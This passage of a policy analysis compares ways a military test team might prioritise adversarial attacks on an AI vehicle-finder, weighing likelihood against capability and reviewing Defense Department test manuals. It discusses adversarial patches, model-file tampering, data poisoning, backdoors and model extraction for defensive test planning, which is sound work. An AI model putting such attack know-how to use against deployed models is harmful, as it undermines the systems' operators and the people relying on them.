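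Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could exploit this when a planner chooses among their projects. A contractor that prefers to have its model tested under plan B could propose C. In the four-attack example, no extra option could make the likelihood rule's tests look better than the capability rule's, but a team would have to check whether that holds in its own case. The result also depends on which scenarios the team lists. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but choosing the scenarios can be just as arbitrary as assigning them.

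A team can lower its largest regret further by choosing between the two rules at random. The formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) multiplies the rules' largest regrets and divides by their sum, which here gives 30 × 12.5 ÷ 42.5, or about 8.8. The team would draw the capability rule's tests with 71 percent probability and the likelihood rule's with 29 percent. But 8.8 is an average over the draw, and once the team has drawn, its regret could still reach 12.5 with the capability rule's tests or 30 with the likelihood rule's.

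### Games in which the defender moves first

The capability rule is a simple case of a Stackelberg game between an attacker and a defender, in which the defender moves first and plans for the attacker's best reply. According to *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017), security agencies including the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service use such models.

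Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied such games to oil pipelines, border patrols and power grids. They wanted civilian security planners to "plan for what is possible, rather than what subjective assessments indicate is likely", which is close to the capability rule. Their reason was that civilian planners were new to judging what an enemy would do, while military planners had long experience of it, so the argument applies less well to a military test team.

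Their power grid example also shows how a crude version of the capability rule can fail. The attackers could cut four power lines, and the defender could make eight lines invulnerable. With no defence, the worst attack would cost $915,023 an hour. An obvious plan is to protect the four lines in that attack and choose the other four as well as possible, which reduces the cost of the attackers' best reply to $538,192 an hour. The best possible defence protects only two of the four lines in the original attack and reduces that cost to $421,028. The cost under the obvious plan is almost 28 percent higher.

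Protecting the worst line first fails because the damage depends on which lines go down together. In the vehicle-finder example, each attack does its harm separately, so fixing the worst one first makes sense. But real attacks can combine. An enemy may need both a tampered model file and a pattern painted on its trucks, in which case the team can stop the attack by blocking whichever is cheaper to block. Scoring the two separately would hide that option.

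In these games the attacker usually sees the defence. Brown and colleagues also studied what happens when it can't, using a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona. With no improvements, the chance of detecting a person crossing was 4 percent. Visible checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter raised it to no more than 11 percent, because the person chose a route around them. A hidden field of sensors and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 percent, though Brown and colleagues expected people to find out about the hidden defences eventually.

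Secrecy can also help protect models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied attackers who develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it against the real one. These attacks can succeed more often when the two models are both defended or both undefended, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended has to guess which kind of substitute to use.

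The test team could go further by choosing its set of tests at random and keeping the choice secret. With 4 units, the best probabilities are about 50 percent for testing the captured-model patch and tampering; 28 percent for camouflage, the printed patch and tampering; and 22 percent for everything except tampering. Suppose the enemy knows these probabilities but not the team's choice. If it tries the captured-model patch, there is a 28 percent chance that the team has left that attack unfixed, so the expected loss is about 20. The expected loss is also about 20 for the printed patch and for tampering, and lower for camouflage. Against an adaptive enemy, the team therefore faces about half the loss of 40 that it would face under the capability rule.

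If the enemy finds out which tests the team drew, the average loss rises to about 60, which is worse than if the team had not chosen tests at random. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) recommends assuming that the attacker knows the defence, partly because the attacker might capture a drone or steal the defender's code. An enemy with a copy of the vehicle-finder can try all three kinds of disguise on it and see which ones the developers have fixed. Random testing therefore suits models that run at a guarded ground station better than models that fly over the enemy's territory.

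Bier's model leads to the opposite advice about secrecy, because its defender prefers to make its defences public. If the attacker can see which targets are well protected, the defender can steer it toward targets that matter less. A test team might similarly announce that tampering no longer works, provided the team would rather face the attack the enemy tries next.

### An attack that the team wrongly ruled out

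We can add a poisoning attack to the example, with a loss of 100 and a testing cost of 3. If the team wrongly believes that the enemy can't get at the training data, both rules miss this attack. The team strikes it off the list under the capability rule and gives it a probability of zero under the likelihood rule, so neither selection changes.

This mistake does more harm to the case for the capability rule. An adaptive enemy will now use poisoning and cause a loss of 100 whichever tests the team has run. The capability rule does better against such an enemy only if the team's list includes the worst attack, so here it loses that advantage. The likelihood rule still does better against an enemy that keeps its habits.

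A team can adjust the threshold to allow for this. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its list lacks an attack this bad, the capability rule's expected advantage against an adaptive enemy shrinks from 30 to 24, and the threshold rises from 29 to 34 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it rises to 45 percent.

Correcting the mistake doesn't necessarily help the capability rule either. Suppose intelligence officers report that poisoning is within reach after all, with a likelihood of 1 percent. Under the capability rule, the team now uses 3 of its 4 units on poisoning and the last one on camouflage. That leaves tampering untested, with a loss of 90, so the worst remaining loss falls only from 100 to 90. The expected remaining loss is 18.5, compared with 4.5 under the likelihood rule, whose tests don't change. The threshold is now 58 percent. The capability rule does poorly when testing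 the worst attack takes many units and the next worst attack is nearly as bad.

Bier makes the related point that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on preventing a smallpox attack, however terrible it would be, because attackers may have no access to the virus or may fear an epidemic among their own people.

### Partial fixes and cheap screening

Few fixes are complete. Bier assumes that no finite amount of spending makes a target perfectly safe, and Shan and Zhuang assume the same. To allow for this, replace (1 − xᵢ) in both formulas with (1 − eᵢxᵢ), where eᵢ is the share of the loss that the fix removes. If that share is the same for all four attacks, a team with 4 units would choose the same tests as before under each rule, except when the fixes are very weak. The threshold moves, however:

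| Share of the loss that each fix removes | Chance of adaptation above which the capability rule does better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 20% | No difference against an adaptive enemy |

Somewhat weaker fixes help the capability rule. They reduce how much harm the likelihood rule prevents against an enemy with fixed habits, but they don't change the worst remaining attack, which nobody tested. But very weak fixes remove the capability rule's advantage. If the developers can cut the harm from tampering only from 90 to 72, tampering remains the worst attack under both rules, so fixing the captured-model patch doesn't reduce the harm from an enemy that always chooses the worst attack.

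In practice, the share of the loss that testing removes will differ between attacks. The developers might be able to stop most tampering by checking the file against a trusted copy, while retraining the model to resist adversarial patches might help only a little. The team should therefore rank attacks by how much loss they expect a test to remove, which may be much less than the loss the attack would cause.

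The team may also be able to test many attacks roughly instead of a few thoroughly. Suppose it spends 1 unit on a quick screening test, using a computer to add many kinds of disguise to existing pictures. The developers then fix the most obvious weaknesses, which halves the loss from every attack the screening covers. The team spends the other 3 units testing camouflage and tampering in full.

| Tests | Expected remaining loss | Worst remaining loss |
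|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, printed patch, tampering | 3.5 | 70 |
| Captured-model patch, tampering | 16 | 40 |
| Screening, camouflage, tampering | 4.75 | 35 |

The screening plan does better than the capability rule's original choice against both kinds of enemy, so a team that counts screening as an option will choose it under that rule. Screening also does better than the likelihood rule's choice once the chance of adaptation is above about 3 percent. The team still won't choose it under the likelihood rule, because 3.5 is less than 4.75, but it will then do much worse if the enemy adapts, in return for doing slightly better if the enemy doesn't.

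If screening cuts losses by only 40 percent, it leaves an expected loss of 5.7 and a worst loss of 42. A team using either rule would reject screening, because another option is slightly better by that rule's measure. Yet screening has the lowest combined loss of the three options whenever the chance of adaptation is between 7 and 84 percent. A team that minimises only one measure can miss a plan that is nearly as good by that measure and much better by the other.

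The screening test has to work only for the two kinds of patch, because the team tests camouflage and tampering in full. It therefore doesn't matter that the team could learn nothing about a tampered file from a screening test made of edited pictures. But RAND's researchers found that printed patches did far less harm to real detectors than digital ones. The developers might therefore spend effort fixing weaknesses that no enemy could exploit outdoors, so the team should check a few of the results with real vehicles before it counts the loss as halved.

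### When the rules agree

The rules often lead to the same tests. In the original example, with complete fixes and no screening, agreement depends partly on the budget:

| Budget | Likelihood rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camouflage | Camouflage |
| 2 | Camouflage, printed patch | Tampering |
| 3 | Camouflage, tampering | Camouflage, tampering |
| 4 | Camouflage, printed patch, tampering | Captured-model patch, tampering |
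| 5 | Camouflage, printed patch, tampering | Printed patch, captured-model patch, tampering |
| 6 | Everything | Everything |

With 6 units, the two rules choose the same tests. With 1 unit, no test the team can run reduces the worst loss, so a team following the capability rule chooses by expected loss instead. The same happens with the last of 3 units, after the team has chosen the tampering test.

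Under the capability rule, a team whose budget grows from 3 units to 4 should drop its camouflage test. A team that publishes a ranked list of tests and works down it can therefore end up with a worse set than one that chooses again when its budget changes. Brown and colleagues make the same objection to the military's lists of assets to defend, which planners extend one item at a time. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would keep it in the center, but with two it might put both somewhere else.

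The rules also agree when the most damaging attacks are likely enough. Suppose the enemy recovers the model from a crashed drone, gets better at breaking into networks and relies less on camouflage. The likelihoods might then be 30 percent for camouflage, 15 percent for the printed patch, 25 percent for the captured-model patch and 20 percent for tampering. With 4 units, the capability rule's tests would leave an expected loss of 12, compared with 17.5 for the likelihood rule's original choice and 18 for the set that skips tampering. The likelihood rule would therefore choose the same tests as the capability rule.

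A rise in the likelihood of the captured-model patch alone wouldn't be enough. If that likelihood passed about 13 percent, a team using the likelihood rule would test the patch, but it would keep the two cheap tests and drop the tampering test to cover the cost.

Equal likelihoods have a similar effect. If all four attacks were equally likely, the expected loss would depend only on the sum of the losses left. Choosing the captured-model patch and tampering would leave 60, while the likelihood rule's original choice would leave 70, so both rules would favour the first pair. Shan and Zhuang found the same in their model of American cities. When the fixed attacker was equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas, the government spent its money the same way whether or not it expected the attacker to adapt. A team that gives every attack the same likelihood because it doesn't know which are more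 likely may therefore be following the capability rule unintentionally.

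## Which rule do current Defense Department test policies follow?

Current policies mix the two rules. Testers have to represent both what an enemy is most likely to do and the most dangerous thing it could do, and they set priorities through a risk assessment. The newest policy, from February 2026, is closer to the capabilities-based rule because it bases priorities on the damage an attack would cause. The Defense Department doesn't explain in its operational testing manuals how to weigh a likely attack against a damaging one, so the people who run each program make much of that choice.

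The policies cover several kinds of testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system and can easily fix its faults. In operational testing, trained military users try the system under realistic conditions. In live fire testing, testers subject the system to physical or cyber attacks to see how well it survives.

### Looking for a model's worst failures

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on the first kind. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering still listed it among the available guidance in February 2026.

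The department advises teams to measure a model's average and worst-case performance separately. For the average, testers can pick a spread of conditions in advance and estimate what happens in between. If the vehicle-finder works at 1,000 feet and at 5,000, they assume it works at 3,000. That assumption is risky with machine learning, because a small change in the picture can cause a sudden failure, and it tends to make a model look more predictable than it is. For the worst case, the department recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and use the result of each attempt to choose the next. It wants teams to repeat both measurements if the model keeps learning in service.

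Here "worst case" means the model's worst behaviour, whatever causes it, so this differs from the capability rule, though it sounds similar. A red team might find that the vehicle-finder misses trucks in a certain evening light, which requires no enemy. It might also find a failure that no enemy could cause, such as one that depends on changing single pixels inside a closed network. A team using the capability rule would still have to decide which failures the enemy could cause.

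The department refers testers to a NIST framework for risk, in which they identify hazards, measure them, and then prioritize "the identified and quantified risks". A team that quantifies risk in the usual way, as likelihood and harm, will follow the likelihood rule. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the team searches for the worst failures first and then uses the risk estimates to decide which to fix.

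The guidebook summarises a directive that sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons. Before development begins, reviewers must check that the planned tests are realistic, allow for possible enemy action, and are sufficient for the potential consequences of an unintended attack, which ties the amount of testing to harm. But the National Academies quote another passage of the directive, which has the Pentagon's test director evaluate whether testing gives enough confidence that both the probability and the consequences of failure are as low as possible. These rules don't apply to the vehicle-finder as long as an analyst decides what to do about its boxes.

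The department left AI-specific cyber risks to be covered in the third version of a separate cyber testing guidebook. That version came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre.

### The attacks that testers must include

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding, unlike the guidebook, and covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, along with a parent instruction and several related manuals. The Pentagon's chief operational tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), still listed the set in July 2026 on the DOT&E page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

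The AI manual covers models that learn from labelled examples, such as the vehicle-finder. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the department considers the test methods for them immature. If the analyst uses a language model to summarise the vehicle-finder's reports, the manual doesn't cover that model.

The AI manual requires live fire testing of a covered system to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. It makes no exception for attacks that seem unlikely, so this requirement is the closest the manual comes to the capability rule. But the requirement names only kinds of attack, so a team could arguably comply by testing one easy example of each, such as one net for evasion and a few mislabelled pictures for poisoning. How much more the team tests depends on a "mission-based risk assessment", which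 must inform the overall test strategy.

The manual's definitions are also loose. Its definition of poisoning covers manipulated data but does not mention an altered model file. The Department of Defense defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which hardly describes stealing a model. A team that took this literally could run an extraction test without checking whether an enemy could copy the vehicle-finder. Interrogation, which means querying a system for information, might cover such copying.

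Testers are supposed to help write contracts that require the developer to hand over the training data and trained parameters. This would give them the access they need for difficult attacks, such as attacking the model as if they had recovered it from a crashed drone. Whether they should assume that an enemy has recovered the model is left to the risk assessment.

The manual also connects model testing to force planning. Testers must keep a set of test pictures hidden from the developers and base it on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defense planning. If planners concentrate on a war over Taiwan, as the interim guidance of March 2025 reportedly did, the test pictures may contain a lot of coastline and little desert. To limit this, the department requires some examples unlike the training data and expects the set to grow over time.

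### The most likely and the most dangerous

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which covers the survivability of all kinds of systems, requires realistic enemies in operational tests. Testers must represent the adversaries' "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". "Validated" means that the responsible intelligence organisation has checked and approved the description of the threat. DOT&E (2014) was already telling testers to confront military units with "validated and representative cyber threat activity".

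"Most likely" comes from the likelihood rule and "most dangerous" from the capability rule, so the department is asking for both. In the earlier example with four attacks, camouflage is the most likely and tampering with the model file is the most damaging. Testing both takes 3 of the 4 available units, which leaves room only for the printed patch. The team therefore runs the same tests as it would under the likelihood rule. The capability rule's selection would not meet the requirement because it leaves out camouflage.

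The likelihood rule passes only because tampering is fairly likely in that example. If its likelihood were 1 percent instead of 10, a team using the likelihood rule would test the other three attacks and miss the most dangerous one. The requirement therefore protects against the typical mistake of each rule. Once the team has covered the two extremes, it helps much less in deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

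The choice of tests also depends on what intelligence officers have validated, which would have ruled out testing for the Soviet typewriter bugs until somebody discovered them. A course of action is also broader than a single attack. If "move supplies at night under camouflage" were validated, the team would still have to choose among dozens of camouflage patterns.

The parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), is similarly ambiguous. It requires operational tests to include the relevant threats "expected within the program's life cycle". "Expected" could mean that an enemy is expected to have a weapon, which is a forecast of capability, or to use it, which is closer to the likelihood rule. Program managers must also focus on emerging or projected threats, so they can't limit themselves to attacks that have already happened. For a drone that will fly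 for 20 years, these requirements call for the kind of forecast that the department's leaders admitted in 2001 they were bad at making.

### From a threat report to a test plan

Intelligence reaches the testers mainly through a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. The usual path is roughly this:

1. A military service or another part of the department writes the report. According to AcqNotes, the Defense Intelligence Agency validates it for the largest programs, and the service or agency concerned does so for smaller ones. Senior officials can waive the report.
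2. A working group of testers, users and technical experts combines the report with what it knows about the system and its mission. This is the mission-based risk assessment, and it has to produce attack scenarios and recommendations for testing.
3. The program's test strategy explains how the system will show that it can perform against the threats in the validated document, as the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes.
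4. The testers write a detailed plan listing the attacks they will portray and whether intelligence officials have validated them. If the program is on DOT&E's oversight list, they must submit the plan at least 30 days before the test.

This works best for threats such as missiles, which an intelligence agency can photograph, count and sometimes buy. Attacks on AI models leave much less to observe. A VOLT report could easily describe an enemy's air defences in detail but include only one paragraph on poisoned training data.

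The department has partly allowed for this. Under the survivability manual, the working group should consider "categories or families of threats" when it lacks detailed information on a threat. For the vehicle-finder, the group could include patterns painted on vehicles as a family without knowing which patterns the enemy has. This is close to planning against a generic enemy, which Pietrucha criticised, but it is better than leaving the family out.

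Some Defense Department testing follows the capability rule, because it doesn't depend on intelligence about the enemy's plans. In cyber tests, the department requires teams to try every starting position that applies to the system, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. It lists three positions: an attacker with no access, one with access to both the hardware and the software, and one with access to the software only. The list oddly omits an attacker who has the hardware but no way into the software, which is roughly the position of an enemy that has just picked up a crashed drone.

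The newest policy, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), goes further. It took effect on 25 February 2026 and covers developmental cyber testing of every system, including early prototypes. It repeats the requirement for the most likely and most dangerous courses of action but drops the word "validated". Testers must also include all relevant methods that attackers have used, and they can draw on public and commercial sources as well as government intelligence. A team could therefore include an attack from a security company's report without waiting for an intelligence agency to confirm it.

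Under the same manual, the working group ranks what to test using five kinds of information. One is the VOLT report, which the group needs only "as available". The other four all concern the defender's own system: the points where an attacker could get in, the functions that matter most to the mission, the system's design and its known weaknesses. When the threat report has little detail, the group has to rank attacks by what an enemy could reach and how much harm it could do there. In practice that is the capability rule, though the group may never have decided to adopt it.

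A team could also make the opposite mistake and take the missing paragraph in a thin report as evidence that nobody is attacking models. The Department of War guards against this by requiring that risk assessments "inform, and not limit" future testing.

### What decides the order

The policies give different bases for setting priorities:

| Policy | What sets the priorities | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
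| Department of Defense, AI guidebook | Risks the team has identified and quantified | Likelihood rule, if the team estimates probabilities |
| Department of Defense, AI manual | Conditions that could push the system outside its limits, including malicious poisoning | Unclear |
| Department of Defense, survivability manual | How much each part of the system matters to the mission, and what could threaten it | Mostly the capability rule |
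| Department of War, cyber manual | The projected impact of cyber effects | Capability rule |
| Department of War, supply-chain tests in the cyber manual | Impact on the mission, and how easily an enemy could get access | Capability rule, adjusted for ease of attack |

The department comes closest to choosing a rule in its 2026 manual, but even there it doesn't fully commit to one. The manual requires risk assessments to consider an adversary's capability and opportunity, but also its "motive or intent", which matters only under the likelihood rule. The passages on setting priorities don't explain how much weight to give motive or intent.

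Suppose two teams assess the vehicle-finder. One ranks attacks by projected impact and puts tampering with the model file first. The other gives more weight to motive and puts camouflage first, because the enemy has to hide trucks every night. Both could cite the manual to defend their order. The survivability manual and NIST's 2012 guide don't set a formula either.

There is a case for leaving this open, because a model that sorts supply requests and one that guides a missile don't need the same balance, and teams could game a fixed formula. But the choice then falls to the program manager, who directs the risk assessment and pays for the resulting tests under the Department of Defense's parent instruction. Program managers generally want their systems to enter service on time, so they have a reason to prefer a list of attacks that their systems will survive.

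The department limits this in several ways. The 2026 manual forbids testers to leave out a component because they know it will fail. The risk assessment must include a wargame in which people playing attackers and defenders work through the scenarios with operators and engineers, and a good attacker may think of something the program manager would rather not test. DOT&E provides an outside check, but only for programs on the oversight list. It can reject their test plans and, according to the Defense Acquisition University, must report to Congress on whether the testing was adequate before a program can move beyond its first limited production run.

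A policy's title is a poor guide to which rule it follows. The Air Force's test instruction is titled "Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation" (Department of the Air Force, *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation*, 2025), but its testers don't necessarily use the capability rule. The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), since abolished, also had "capabilities" in its name, yet it didn't make planners consider a wide range of enemies.

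### The advice from 2023

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that Air Force testing cannot cover every way of hacking into an AI model, so it wanted several layers of defence. One was a "zero-trust" network, which keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside.

The committee recommended adding attacks on the AI itself to the usual cyber tests. These would try to make the model unavailable, corrupt its answers, and steal the model or its training data. The committee wanted a well-resourced red team with up-to-date knowledge of attacks. The red team would look for ways to fool or poison the model, developers would train the model to resist these attacks, and testers would check whether the training had worked.

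Under this arrangement, the red team largely decides which attacks get tested. Its choices will resemble those of the capability rule if it has the enemy's skills and access and picks the most damaging attack. If it is weaker than the enemy, or prefers clever attacks, the tests will reflect its limits or preferences instead. A red team that shared the committee's concern about ordinary intrusion would test how easily someone could reach the model file before it tested elaborate paint patterns.

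The committee also noted that the Air Force tests systems against their requirements, so an ordinary test can expose an attack that pushes performance below the required level. But if the requirement specifies only an average detection rate, the test could miss an attack that hides one rare type of vehicle.

The department has since put much of this advice into policy for all the services, though not necessarily because of the study. The AI manual of December 2024 made attacks on models a required part of live fire testing. The 2026 cyber manual lists poisoned model parameters and model extraction among the attacks to consider, filling two gaps in the earlier definitions. DARPA's SABER programme is a step in the same direction.

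The Department of War also wants testers to assess what happens when an enemy exploits several weaknesses at once. That would cover combined attacks, such as a model file altered to respond to a painted truck. The department describes searches for hidden malicious code in which testers feed a system many automatically generated inputs to try to set off a trigger. This might expose a crude backdoor, but no team can try every trigger, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

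These are requirements and recommendations, and they don't show how many models testers have actually attacked or what happened when they did.

### If there are too few testers

All of this takes skilled people. The 2026 manual tells programs to plan for "low-supply but high-demand" cyber test teams and to book ranges and laboratories long in advance. Red teams that work on the department's own networks need National Security Agency certification, so a program can't quickly hire more of them.

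The four-attack example shows roughly how a shortage affects each rule. The table shows the loss each rule is meant to minimise.

| Budget | Likelihood rule: expected remaining loss | Capability rule: worst remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 70 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 70 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 90 |

Losing one unit out of four leaves the team worse off under both rules. With 2 units, the capability rule seems to hold up better because the worst remaining loss stays at 70, but the team has to drop its camouflage test, and its expected loss rises from 9.5 to 19.5. The team also can no longer meet the department's requirement to test both the most likely and the most dangerous attack, which takes 3 units. It would have to test one of them superficially or ask for an exception.

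A shortage of skilled people probably makes the capability rule harder to follow than a general budget cut does. The Department of Defense wants testers to automate as much as they can, but automation is better for running a fixed list of attacks than for finding new ones. A team that loses its best attackers may keep running nearly as many tests as before, with a growing share of those tests covering old attacks.

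With fewer staff, DOT&E would have less time to review each plan and would be less likely to notice that a program had left out its most awkward attack. The program manager's own priorities would therefore go unchallenged more often.

Testers can save some effort with what the department calls a "white card", a simulated event that replaces a step too expensive or impractical to test live. For a backdoor, the referee could declare that the enemy has already bribed a labeller. The testers would then plant the backdoor themselves and see whether anyone noticed the missing trucks. White cards let a team using the capability rule test the most damaging attacks with much less effort. The team would learn how much harm the backdoor could do, but it would still need intelligence officers to judge whether the enemy could plant one.
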